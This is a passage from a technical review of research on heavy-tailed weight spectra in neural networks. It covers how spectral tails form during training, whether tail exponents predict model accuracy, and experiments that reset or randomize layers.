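They examined this with a teacher that depends on five perpendicular directions, using 5,000 examples and 2,500 hidden units. The spectrum was again unchanged under gradient descent (test error 0.339), had one spike under SGD (0.108) and had a heavy tail under Adam (0.087). They then measured the angles between the space spanned by the teacher's five directions and the space spanned by the eigenvectors of the 100 largest eigenvalues. A random 100-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space would contain, on average, a tenth of the squared length of any given direction.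 Alignment became much stronger under Adam than under the other two methods. In another Adam run, five spikes stood above a heavy-tailed bulk, their eigenvectors aligned with the teacher's five directions, and the test error was 0.017.

A tail can thus contain what the network has learned, but not only that. The first layer needs only five dimensions to represent a teacher with five directions, so most of the 100 eigenvectors in the tail must represent something else. A tail can also contain nothing useful. When Wang and colleagues drew the starting weights from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the spectrum was still heavy-tailed after training, but the test error was 1.475, worse than always guessing the average label.

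### Heavy tails without batch noise

Wang and colleagues' Adam runs used batches, so batch noise could have contributed to their heavy tails. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed this noise by computing every gradient from all the training examples. They used a network of the same size and a teacher with a single direction. They trained only the first layer this way, then fitted the second by ridge regression on new examples. The first layer's training was therefore deterministic once the starting weights and data were fixed.

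Heavy tails still appeared, both with Adam and with plain gradient descent:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | After the first step | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | Spike | By step 10 |
| Adam | 0.2 | Spike | Beginning at step 50 |
| Adam | 0.1 | Spike | Between steps 100 and 10,000 |
| Adam | 0.01 | No spike | Between steps 10,000 and 1,000,000 |
| Gradient descent | 2,000 | Spike | By step 10 |

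The threshold formula in the first section explains why the two optimisers need such different learning rates. For a 1,500 × 1,000 matrix of entries with variance 1, a rank-one signal produces a spike if its strength θ exceeds about 35. The largest singular value of the first gradient is roughly 0.02, according to the formula for that gradient, so gradient descent needs a learning rate of nearly 2,000 to produce a spike. Adam's first step changes every entry by nearly the same magnitude, whatever the size of the gradient. In Kothapalli and colleagues' simulations, the largest singular value of that step was about 3,200 times the learning rate for a matrix of this size. Adam therefore needs a learning rate above 0.011, which agrees with the lack of a spike at a learning rate of 0.01.

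Step size matters as well as the total distance the weights can travel. Ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 1 can move each weight by about 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps can move it by up to 100, but they produced no heavy tail. Small steps may keep changing direction and cancel out, or they may lead to a different solution.

These tails also differ in origin from those in the shallow-network theory of Defilippis and colleagues, where the tail copies a power law in the teacher. Here the teacher has one direction and the inputs vary equally in all directions, so neither contains a power law to copy. There is also no batch noise, so the tail must come from how large deterministic steps reshape the matrix.

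The evidence for heavy tails in these runs comes mainly from histograms and fitted exponents, and the exponents are less informative than they look. For the Adam runs that performed well after ten steps, Kothapalli and colleagues report exponents (α) between 2 and 2.5 from one of their two fitting methods. An untrained random matrix of this shape already gives α of about 2.45 if the fit starts at the median eigenvalue. The histograms show that the bulk changed shape, but the tails in these runs were not formally tested for a power law.

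Rescaling the weights after every update to keep their total squared size constant made the tails much heavier. With this rescaling, ten steps gave exponents of 1.58 with gradient descent and 1.59 with Adam, in the range that Martin and Mahoney call very heavy-tailed. Heavy tails also appeared in selected layers of two deeper image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, after ten full-batch Adam steps on real images. A heavy tail can therefore form long before a network is well trained, which complicates its use as a sign that training is complete.

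### How a spike turns into a tail

Kothapalli and colleagues followed the change from spike to tail most closely in the Adam run with a learning rate of 0.2. A spike appeared at step 1, the bulk began to decay at step 5 and had decayed further by step 10, and a heavy tail was forming by step 50. These changes came in the same order as Martin and Mahoney's phases.

The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix whose factors are the vector of second-layer weights and the correlation between the inputs and the labels. This correlation points partly along the teacher's direction. A large step adds a large multiple of the matrix to the random starting weights. The leading singular vectors of the weight matrix then nearly match those of the update, and a spike appears in the spectrum.

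The effect of later updates on the singular values depends on the direction of those updates. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has singular values 10 and 1, a rank-one update of strength 3 exactly along the larger singular direction changes them to 13 and 1, so only the spike grows. If the update lies halfway between the two singular directions, the values become 11.7 and 2.3, so the smaller one more than doubles.

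Kothapalli and colleagues measured how closely the singular vectors of the weight matrix aligned with those of the latest update by squaring their dot products. After one step, one pair of vectors had an overlap close to 1. By step 10, that large overlap had disappeared and many pairs had smaller overlaps. Updates were by then changing many singular values at once, which could spread the spike's strength into the bulk.

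With gradient descent at a learning rate of 2,000, the spike shrank by an order of magnitude between steps 5 and 6. To shrink it that much in one step, the update must have pointed mostly against it, as happens when a step overshoots a minimum. At the same time, the overlap with the update's leading vector spread over many singular vectors.

This account describes observations, and only the part about the first training step has a proof. That proof treats Adam's step as exactly rank-one for large datasets, but in the simulations the leading direction contained only about 69 per cent of the step's squared size, and the rest affected other directions. The paper's first version, *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, traces the heavy tail to the spike, yet the run at a learning rate of 0.01 had no spike after the first step and still eventually developed a heavy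 tail. A spike may have formed later in that run, or there may be a second route to heavy tails.

### How long a tail takes to form

Zongmin Liu, who worked on that study, later analysed 330 full-batch runs of similar two-layer networks to find how many steps separate the spike from the tail (*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, 2026). Most used Adam, with n = 200, 500 or 1,000 inputs, 1.5n hidden units and 4n examples.

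For each run, Liu recorded the first checkpoint at which the spectrum met four conditions. The fitted exponent had to be between 1.4 and 3.0, and a power law had to fit reasonably well. The largest eigenvalues could hold at most 85 per cent of the measured total, and the effective rank had to be higher than when the spectrum had only a spike. These conditions identify a spectrum that has spread out from a single spike, but they are too loose to establish a power law.

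In the runs that met them, the number of steps τ roughly followed

τ ≈ C Δ^(−0.626) n^(0.772),

where C is a constant and Δ is the distance between the largest eigenvalue and the edge of the bulk after the first step, with X divided by n. A gap ten times as large makes the tail appear about four times sooner. For the same gap, doubling n delays it by about 70 per cent. The formula accounts for 68 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of τ.

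In practice, τ depends less on n than it appears to in the formula, because the gap also depends on n. In Liu's analysis of Adam's first step, the spike grows in proportion to η² times the number of hidden units. Substituting this into the formula makes τ proportional to η^(−1.25) n^(0.15). Doubling the size of the network at a fixed learning rate would then delay the tail by only about 11 per cent, while dividing the learning rate by ten would make the tail take about 18 times as long to appear. This is roughly consistent with the results of Kothapalli and colleagues, who saw a tail after 10 steps at a learning rate of 1 and after 50 steps at 0.2. Scaling up from the first figure gives 75 steps for the second.

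Many runs had not developed a tail when they ended, typically after 200 steps. Liu treats these runs as right-censored, as a medical study does with patients who are still alive when it ends. Leaving them out would make tails seem to form faster than they do. For example, if two runs develop tails at steps 10 and 40 and a third has none by step 200, averaging only the first two gives an onset of 25. In Liu's model, a run with a tail contributes the probability of its observed onset to the likelihood, and a run without one contributes the probability that onset comes after the last step. Including n lowered this model's AIC from 706.6 to 628.7. AIC balances fit against the number of parameters, and lower is better.

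However, the model assumes that onset times follow a log-normal distribution, which implies that every run eventually develops a tail. It therefore cannot distinguish a run that will develop a tail late from one that never will.

Liu also proves that Adam does not spread a spike automatically. If every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, and Adam's small stabilising constant is negligible, every update also has rank one. A second theorem derives the scaling formula by assuming that updates spread their strength over many singular directions at a rate proportional to Δ^γ n^(−ρ), where γ and ρ are the exponents of the formula. Because the theorem assumes this scaling, it does not explain why the exponents are 0.626 and 0.772. Measurements during training support the assumption that updates spread, since the spreading increased before tails appeared.

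The formula may not hold for real data. In a small check on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, the average gap after the first step was zero at every learning rate. With a gap of zero, the formula predicts an infinite wait, yet at a learning rate of 0.1 every run met the conditions for a tail within 40 steps.

The three studies' results for plain gradient descent also conflict. Kothapalli and colleagues obtained a tail with it, but Wang and colleagues did not, and none of Liu's gradient-descent runs met the conditions. Wang and colleagues trained both layers and used only learning rates at which training converged, while Kothapalli and colleagues fixed the second layer and stopped after a few very large steps. The studies' different definitions of a tail may also contribute. Noise-free tails are therefore better established for Adam than for gradient descent.

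### From the final spectrum back to the path

Heavy tails can form without batch noise, as the noise-free runs show. A heavy tail is therefore not evidence that Dyson-type noise shaped a layer, even if the gaps between the layer's eigenvalues follow the Wigner surmise.

The noise-free runs show that heavy tails can form without noise, but noise may still matter in ordinary training. Hodgkinson and Mahoney suggested that heavy-tailed spectra might come partly from noise and partly from correlations between the weights, and these runs don't rule that out. They make Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment harder to interpret, because the small-batch runs took more steps, and the extra steps could have produced a tail without noise.

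A spectrum can become heavy-tailed through large full-batch steps, Adam with small batches, a few large Adam steps followed by SGD, or heavy-tailed starting weights. The final spectrum doesn't show when the tail appeared. Liu points out that runs whose tails appear at step 5 and step 190 may end with similar exponents, but offers this as a reason to study onset times, not as a result measured on matched runs.

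Networks that compute the same function can have different weight spectra. Liu gives an example with two linear layers, A and B, which together compute BA. Replacing A with SA and B with BS⁻¹, for any invertible matrix S, leaves the product unchanged because BS⁻¹SA = BA. The network's outputs and loss stay the same, but the spectrum of its first layer can be very different.

A final spectrum can still rule out some training histories if the starting weights and training setup are known. In Wang and colleagues' network, for example, gradient descent on a wide first layer with a learning rate below their limit could not have changed the shape of the bulk. Such exclusions depend on theorems or control runs for the specific setup, and these do not exist for large language models. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026)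 still describes the dynamical origin of the structure in trained spectra as an open problem.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from two-layer networks with random inputs and targets that depend on one or a few directions. Even in this simplified setting, one heavy tail formed without noise is enough to show that noise isn't always needed, but it is limited evidence about what causes the tails in AlexNet or a language model. The full-batch runs on VGG11 and ResNet18 stopped after ten steps, so they do not show whether such early tails last until the end of training.

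### What checkpoints add

Weights saved during training can show whether a tail was present at the start and, if not, when it formed, whether that was before or after the loss fell, and whether a spike came first. Their singular vectors can show how a learned direction spreads through the spectrum. The checkpoints have to be close together early on, because a run that first saves its weights at step 1,000 would miss the whole sequence that Kothapalli and colleagues saw in 50 steps.

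Even closely spaced checkpoints do not separate batch noise from the mean gradient, because the difference between two saved weight matrices includes the effects of both. To separate them, one could train twice from the same checkpoint, once with small batches and once with the full-batch gradient, keeping the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps the same. If the tail grew equally in both runs, batch noise would not be needed for it to grow at that stage. If it grew only with small batches, noise would be the likely cause, and repeating the comparison from later checkpoints would show when noise began to matter.

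## Comparisons of tail exponents with model performance

A network's final spectrum might show how well it performs, even though it does not reveal which path training took. Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts that better models have layers with smaller α, down to about 2. If so, anyone could judge a published model from its weights, without test data. Several groups have compared spectra with performance, and their results depend on which networks they compare and how they combine the layers' exponents.

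### Image classifiers of increasing depth

Martin and colleagues related the published accuracies of released models to four numbers computed from the weights, each averaged over all layers. Two of them, the logarithm of the sum of a layer's eigenvalues (the Frobenius norm) and the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, λ_max (the spectral norm), measure only the size of the weights. The other two, weighted α (α log₁₀ λ_max) and the α-norm (log₁₀ Σλ^α), also use the fitted exponent α. For all four, a smaller value should mean a better model.

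Weighted α depends on both the shape and the scale of the spectrum. Doubling every weight in a layer leaves α unchanged but multiplies λ_max by 4, which adds 0.6α to weighted α.

The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit to accuracy, followed by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of −1 means that the more accurate model in every pair has the smaller value of the other measure.

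| Family | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted α | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88 / −0.79 | 0.98 / −0.93 | 0.92 / −0.93 | 0.96 / −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 / −1 | 0.90 / −1 | 0.96 / −1 | 0.90 / −1 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.81 / −0.79 | 0.74 / −0.79 | 0.89 / −0.89 | 0.88 / −0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 / −1 | 0.99 / −1 | 0.98 / −1 | 0.97 / −1 |

(The paper's own table counts six VGG models, but the accompanying figure covers eight.)

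All four numbers rank the models well, and the exponent adds information only in the collection of 19 ResNets. Within a family, the models differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth would therefore rank them well, and four or five models are too few to show which quantity matters.

The table does not include plain α. Martin and colleagues say that the average α predicts trends less well as depth changes. Joseph Wilson and colleagues later tested it on the same released weights in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, using Spearman's rank correlation (the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks). The correlation between average α and accuracy was −0.70 for ResNet, 0 for DenseNet and +0.95 for VGG, where a smaller α went with a worse model. The spectral norm alone gave −1, −1 and −0.98, so most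 of weighted α's success in these families came from λ_max.

Martin and colleagues' summary of their wider survey covers only 108 vision models, from 17 architectures. They included an architecture only if it had at least five models and its metrics correlated positively with test error. The second condition excludes the architectures where the method failed, so the summary cannot show how often it works. The table also lists mean R² values of about 3.9, which makes its averages hard to interpret because R² cannot exceed 1.

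### GPT and GPT-2

Average α did better at separating a poorly trained model from a well-trained one. OpenAI's first GPT has the same number of layers as GPT-2 small, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on more and better data. Some layers in GPT have exponents as high as 12, while all the exponents in GPT-2 small are about 6 or lower.

A lower weighted α should indicate a better model, but it was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small, which is the better of the two. GPT's value was misleadingly low because some of its layers have abnormally small largest eigenvalues (λ_max), a defect that Martin and colleagues call scale collapse. This is a good reason to examine α and λ_max separately, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

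Among the larger GPT-2 models, the pattern was reversed. Weighted α fell from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17 as model size increased, while average α was essentially flat at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81, although Martin and colleagues describe it as decreasing with size.

### Translation models with known settings

Yang and colleagues trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, rather than using released models, whose developers had already chosen the settings. They varied the amount of data (from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs), the learning rate, the width and the depth. They then compared 28 metrics with the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

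Test error differs from the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. If one model has a training error of 5 per cent and a test error of 15 per cent, and another has a training error of 25 per cent and a test error of 28 per cent, the second has the smaller gap but is clearly worse. Much earlier work tested metrics against the gap. This is harmless when every model fits its training data perfectly, but language models rarely do.

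Metrics based on the size of the weights tracked the generalization gap but often ranked the models in the wrong order for BLEU. Shape metrics, which describe how a spectrum tapers off, tracked BLEU better. Over the course of training, the decay rate of an exponential fitted to the spectrum had the highest median rank correlation, followed by the cut-off rate of a truncated power law. The useful information was therefore how quickly the spectrum falls, which can be measured without fitting a power law.

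The relation also depended on good training settings. Yang and colleagues estimated the best settings for each amount of data, and at these settings models trained on more data had heavier tails and higher BLEU scores. Away from these settings, the relation could reverse. When they added runs with very large learning rates (1.5 and 2.0), the overall trend reversed even where the trends within groups did not. They respond that the theory is meant for well-trained models and that poorly trained ones bias the comparison. That is a reasonable limit on a theory but a problem for a diagnostic tool, since someone who has only the weights may not know whether the learning rate was a good choice.

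Yang and colleagues also examined 51 released language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They assumed that the larger models in each family were better and checked whether the metrics ranked them that way, rather than comparing the metrics with measured performance. Shape metrics generally did better than size metrics, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. In a grid of 24 small BERT models, the cut-off rate correctly ranked wider models above narrower ones but wrongly ranked shallower models above deeper ones.

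### How pooling reverses a correlation

A trend can hold within every group of models and reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have an average α of 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 80 and 82 per cent, while two deep ones have 3.6 and 3.4 and accuracies of 90 and 92 per cent. At each depth, the network with the smaller α is more accurate, but both deep networks have a larger α and higher accuracy than either shallow one.

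Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image classifiers from a 2020 contest on predicting generalization. The organizers had sorted the models into ten groups. Models in the same group had the same depth and differed mainly in batch size, dropout and weight decay. In all ten groups, average α fell as test accuracy rose, with Kendall correlations from −0.10 to −0.87. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the four groups trained on photographs of house numbers, which had 7, 10, 10 and 13 layers, α rose with accuracy.

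The spectral norm showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy within the groups, though only barely in one of them, and falling with accuracy in the pooled house-number models. Classical theory bounds a network's error by the size of its weights and so predicts that smaller norms are better, which matches the pooled trend but not the trends within groups. Both trends are real, but the trend within a group reflects the choice of training settings at a given depth, while the pooled trend mostly reflects differences between architectures.

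Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted α works because it combines the two measures and so removes the paradox. This holds for the house-number models, where the correlation between weighted α and performance had the expected sign in all four groups. In the six groups trained on CIFAR10, however, the correlation averaged +0.11, and in one it was +0.70, strongly in the wrong direction. Plain α correlated with performance more consistently among models of the same depth.

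The within-group results are the best evidence in this literature that α tracks quality, since they exclude depth as an explanation, but they don't exclude a common cause. For example, smaller batches can both produce heavier tails and improve accuracy, as they did in Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because one group used a batch size of 1,024 throughout and still had a correlation of −0.87. But the models in that group differed in dropout and weight decay, which also affect both the spectrum and accuracy. Martin and Mahoney acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

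### SETOL and the case for α = 2

Two theories try to explain why spectra should track model quality. In *SETOL* (2025), Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs start from the student–teacher model of statistical physics, where the overlap between student and teacher measures how well the student generalizes. They extend this model from single units to a whole weight matrix and average the squared overlap over possible students. For large matrices, this average depends on the spectrum, so they can estimate a real layer's quality from its measured spectrum. They call the theory semi-empirical because it puts measured inputs into a derived formula, as some older methods of quantum chemistry do.

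The derivation assumes that what generalizes is concentrated in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. It also leads to a condition for ideal learning, which is that the eigenvalues in this upper part of the spectrum multiply to 1. The condition is called ERG after the exact renormalization group, a technique for simplifying physical systems one scale at a time.

Martin and Hinrichs expect overfitting when α falls below 2, a threshold based mainly on observation. The mean of an infinite power-law tail also diverges at α = 2, but in a finite layer the largest eigenvalue's share of the tail's total grows gradually as α falls. With 100 eigenvalues at their typical positions in the tail, that share is about 5 per cent when α = 3, 19 per cent when α = 2 and 61 per cent when α = 1.5. A few directions therefore dominate a layer whose α is well below 2. This makes overfitting plausible but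 does not prove it, because a task may need only a few directions.

The ERG condition alone doesn't imply α = 2. In a pure power-law tail, the average of ln λ is ln λ_min + 1/(α − 1). The eigenvalues therefore multiply to 1 if the tail starts at 0.37 for α = 2 or at 0.61 for α = 3, and any other exponent also has a suitable starting point. Any link between the condition and α = 2 must depend on where the tails of real layers begin.

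Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory on a three-layer network. They examined the effect of keeping only the upper part of a layer's spectrum, and they overloaded individual layers by training them unevenly. They report excellent agreement with the theory's main assumptions and good alignment between α and the ERG condition, both in this network and in large released models. This alignment supports the theory's internal consistency, but it is weaker evidence about performance because both measures come from the same eigenvalues.

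### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson and colleagues evaluate a network's features statistically. Like Hodgkinson and colleagues, they separate the features from the final weights. Suppose we draw the final weights at random from a Gaussian distribution. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the correct training labels, averaged over these draws, and good features make it fairly high. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a lower free energy means better features.

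Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its training labels exactly, using the smallest final weights that can do so. These weights then carry enough information about the features to replace them in the formula. After dropping terms that are equal for all models trained on the same data, they obtain

F = (c/2)⟨λ⟩ − ½⟨ln λ⟩ + ½ ln(2π/c),

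where the brackets are averages over the eigenvalues of the final layer and c sets how narrow the Gaussian is. The value of c that minimises F is 1/⟨λ⟩, which gives

F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean).

Only the last term differs between models. For eigenvalues 9 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is √9 = 3, so the term is ½ ln(5/3), or 0.26. For 6 and 4, the arithmetic mean is still 5 but the geometric mean is 4.90, so the term is 0.01. The term is zero when the two eigenvalues are equal, so the free energy is lowest there.

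This is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy tails are good. For a pure power law, the term is 0.10 when α = 3 and 0.48 when α = 2.2, so the heavier tail looks worse. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, among the spectra they consider, the free energy is lowest in the limit of the Marchenko–Pastur law, the spectrum of an untrained layer. They reply that random weights generally cannot fit a complex training set, so only networks that do fit it should be compared, and among those the free energy is lowest for the spectrum closest to Marchenko–Pastur. On this account, a layer must depart from randomness to fit the data, but departing further than necessary is a disadvantage.

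### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

Wilson and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.71 between the free energy and accuracy for vision models from the torchvision library. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models, with accuracy measured on predicting the last word of a passage. It was −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, with accuracy measured on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

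With only six models, a correlation at least as strong in the predicted direction would occur about 9 per cent of the time for Pythia and 5 per cent for Qwen3.5 even if the free energy had no relation to accuracy. The language models also have more outputs than features, which requires a second version of the formula. Wilson and colleagues say this version does not immediately allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features, although it works better than they expected.

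The −0.71 correlation excludes two kinds of vision model for which the method failed. The pooled correlation was 0 for models with dropout just before the last layer and +0.14 for vision transformers. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final weights, and that dividing a vision transformer into features and final weights may be too crude. No one has tested either explanation separately.

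### The optimal heaviness

To connect the free energy with tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that trained spectra follow the HTMP ensemble, with exponential cut-off e^(−βλ). They define heaviness as h = κ/β, where κ is the ensemble's repulsion parameter, and prove that for a given κ, one value of h minimises the free energy. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, this value is 2r/c, where r is the aspect ratio n/m.

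The name "heaviness" is misleading, because the mean eigenvalue in this model is h/(2r). The heaviness is optimal when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c, so the optimum fixes the scale of the spectrum, not the shape of its tail. Wilson and colleagues do call h "scale-based" and say that the mean seems to matter as well as the tail.

They also prove that once h is optimal, the free energy falls as κ rises. At a fixed β, a larger κ makes the tail heavier. But keeping h optimal requires raising β along with κ, and the ratio of the spectrum's variance to its squared mean is then r(1 + 2/κ), which falls as κ rises. In the Pythia models, h reached its optimum early and κ kept rising while test error fell. If the smallest eigenvalues were negligible, the fitted spectra became narrower relative to their mean as the models improved.

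Wilson and colleagues followed a ResNet50 image classifier through 200 epochs on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. The free energy tracked the test loss, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, and test error was lowest when h reached its predicted optimum. The match at the optimum is not a successful prediction, because they had set c to one over the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. The optimum is the point where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c, so it had to fall at that epoch as long as the fitted curve reproduced the mean. When they recalculated c at every epoch, which requires no test data, the correlation was very poor. They list this as a limitation and say that deriving c in advance would allow training to stop at the right time. For Pythia, both choices of c worked.

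### Newer weights for the same architectures

The most informative check on the 2021 results is a comparison in Wilson and colleagues' appendix. Since 2021, the torchvision library has replaced the weights of many models with better ones. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and accuracy, for the weights used in 2021 and for those available in May 2026. All the correlations should be negative.

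| Vision models | Free energy | Weighted α | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 weights: ResNet | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| 2021 weights: ResNet, VGG and DenseNet pooled | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| 2026 weights: ResNet | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2026 weights: all without dropout, excluding vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2026 weights: dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
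| 2026 weights: vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Weighted α ranked the ResNets perfectly in 2021 but hardly at all in 2026, and its correlation with accuracy now has the wrong sign in the largest pooled set. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer weights so finely that the weights have become over-regularised in some sense. Whatever the reason, the relation between spectrum and accuracy in 2021 depended on how developers trained the networks at the time and was not a fixed property of the architectures. The free energy does better on the newer weights, but researchers have tested it much less, and its correlations may not survive the next change in training methods.

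### Size, data and training length

Developers who build a larger model usually also train it on more data, for longer and with more care. All of these can improve performance and change the spectrum. A correlation between α and accuracy among released models may therefore mean only that both depend on the resources used in training. In the Pythia and Qwen3.5 series, for example, the number of parameters would probably predict accuracy at least as well as the free energy does, and it requires no eigenvalue computation.

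The weights also contain much information about accuracy that is not specific to heavy tails. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes 120,000 small convolutional networks trained on four datasets. Predictors that used only simple statistics of the weights ranked these networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. The comparison with α is not quite fair, because these predictors have to learn from networks of known accuracy, whereas α needs no examples. Still, a spectral measure is useful only if it adds information beyond simple statistics and the known size of the model.

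Correlation among released models can support using spectra to find layers worth inspecting within one family, such as the ones in GPT with a very large α or an abnormally small λ_max. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to compare models of equal size, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and check whether α still separates the good ones from the bad. The contest models come closest to this, but their training settings could have changed α and accuracy independently. Only experiments that change the spectrum itself can exclude that possibility.

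## Experiments that alter trained weights or fix their spectra

Changing a network's spectrum and measuring the effect on its accuracy can separate causes from correlations. In November 2026, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced single layers of trained networks with untrained layers, and trained other networks with their singular values held fixed. Other researchers have deleted parts of the spectrum from trained language models. These experiments are strong evidence against α as a measure of quality, but they show that the directions with the largest singular values often matter a lot.

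### How one spectrum can belong to many functions

The singular value decomposition factors a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The matrix maps each input direction, a column of V, to an output direction, the matching column of U, and scales it by the matching singular value in Σ. The spectrum includes the singular values but not the directions in U and V.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the first section triples the input (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also has singular values 3 and 1, but it triples (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. Two layers that amplify different features can therefore have identical spectra. In a 512 × 512 matrix, the singular values account for 512 of the 262,144 degrees of freedom, and the singular vectors account for the rest.

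A layer's eigenvalues alone cannot determine what it does. Training might still reach good solutions only through certain spectra, but experiments are needed to test this.

### Resetting and randomizing layers

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had found that only some layers of a trained network can be reset to their untrained values with little loss of accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues used this to test α. Their 100 digit-recognition networks had five hidden layers of 512 units and were trained on MNIST. Average test accuracy was 96.8 per cent, and each layer's average α was between 2 and 6, the range that Martin's group considers healthy. They then changed one layer at a time, either resetting it to its own starting values or randomizing it with new values drawn from the same distribution.

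| Layer | Average α after training | Accuracy change after reset (points) | Accuracy change after randomizing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (784 inputs) | 4.82 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | 4.21 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | 4.13 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | 4.14 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | 4.19 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 (10 outputs) | 3.79 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Resetting any of layers 3 to 5 lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Yet in both cases α varied widely and was usually well above 6. Among the 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers mentioned earlier, α had a median of 9.0 and ranged from 3.5 to 57, with 16.6 per cent of values between 2 and 6. Some networks therefore stayed accurate when a layer's α was far outside the healthy range, and others failed when it was inside. The rank correlation between α and accuracy averaged −0.05 across layers. Weighted α, the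 spectral norm and four other measures computed from the weights did no better.

α cannot distinguish layers reset to their starting values from layers given new random values, because both sets of values come from the same distribution. Their spectra therefore have the same statistics, and no measure based on the spectrum could separate them. The experiment is informative because it shows that two layers with statistically identical spectra can differ by 85 points in their effect on the network's accuracy.

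The difference comes from how the matrix fits the neighbouring layers, which adapted to its starting values during training. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave a randomized layer the signs of its original starting weights and kept the new magnitudes, the network recovered some accuracy. They also ran the test images through each changed layer and counted how often its units differed from the original layer's in whether they activated. This measure, which requires data, had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy.

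### Larger models

Mason-Williams and colleagues also randomized each layer ten times in ResNet34, ViT, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large. The average rank correlations between α and accuracy were 0.006, −0.036, −0.038 and −0.134, respectively. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because α differs only by chance between random matrices of the same shape, and chance differences could not predict accuracy even if α were an excellent guide to trained layers.

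A more useful measure is how often a model stayed within 10 per cent of its original accuracy. The table includes both resets and random draws for the MNIST networks and Pythia-1B, whose developers published its starting weights.

| Model | Accuracy kept when the new α was between 2 and 6 | Accuracy kept when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet34 | 0 of 25 | 2% |
| ViT | 12 of 12 | 84% |
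| GPT-2 | 5 of 7 | 90% |
| GPT-2 Large | 7 of 8 | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | No cases | 80% |

(The paper prints these shares as the true and false positive rates of α, but they match its counts of layers only when read this way.)

Most transformer layers are individually dispensable. In GPT-2 Large, randomizing the matrix that produces a block's queries, keys and values lowered accuracy from 43.9 to 43.6 per cent on average. A likely reason is that each block adds its output to its input, so the signal can pass around a damaged layer. This also explains why resetting and randomizing the same type of matrix had nearly equal effects in Pythia-1B, where accuracy fell from 47.7 per cent to 42.2 after a reset and 41.6 after randomizing.

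### Whether the altered networks are equivalent

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that a quality measure should stay the same when the network's function does, and they treat resetting unimportant layers as a change that preserves function. These resets preserve it only approximately. Even resetting layer 4, the mildest case, raised the error rate of the MNIST networks from 3.2 to 4.6 per cent. The loss rose by 0.30 to 0.36 for layers 3 to 5, so the probability assigned to the correct digit typically fell by 26 to 30 per cent.

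Liu's example of two linear layers is an exact version of the argument, and it extends to networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 changes the spectrum but not the network's output. For example, if two units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1, and rescaling the first unit changes them to 9 and 1. Rescaling hundreds of units by widely spread factors could give a layer a heavy tail without changing the network's predictions.

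Mason-Williams and colleagues prove the narrower result that multiplying a whole layer by a single factor b and dividing the next layer by b changes each layer's norms but not its α. They add that averaging over layers would not remove this change in the norms, which is wrong for the logarithmic norms that Martin and colleagues averaged. The rescaling adds 2 log b to the logarithm of one layer's largest eigenvalue and subtracts the same amount from the next layer's, so the average stays the same.

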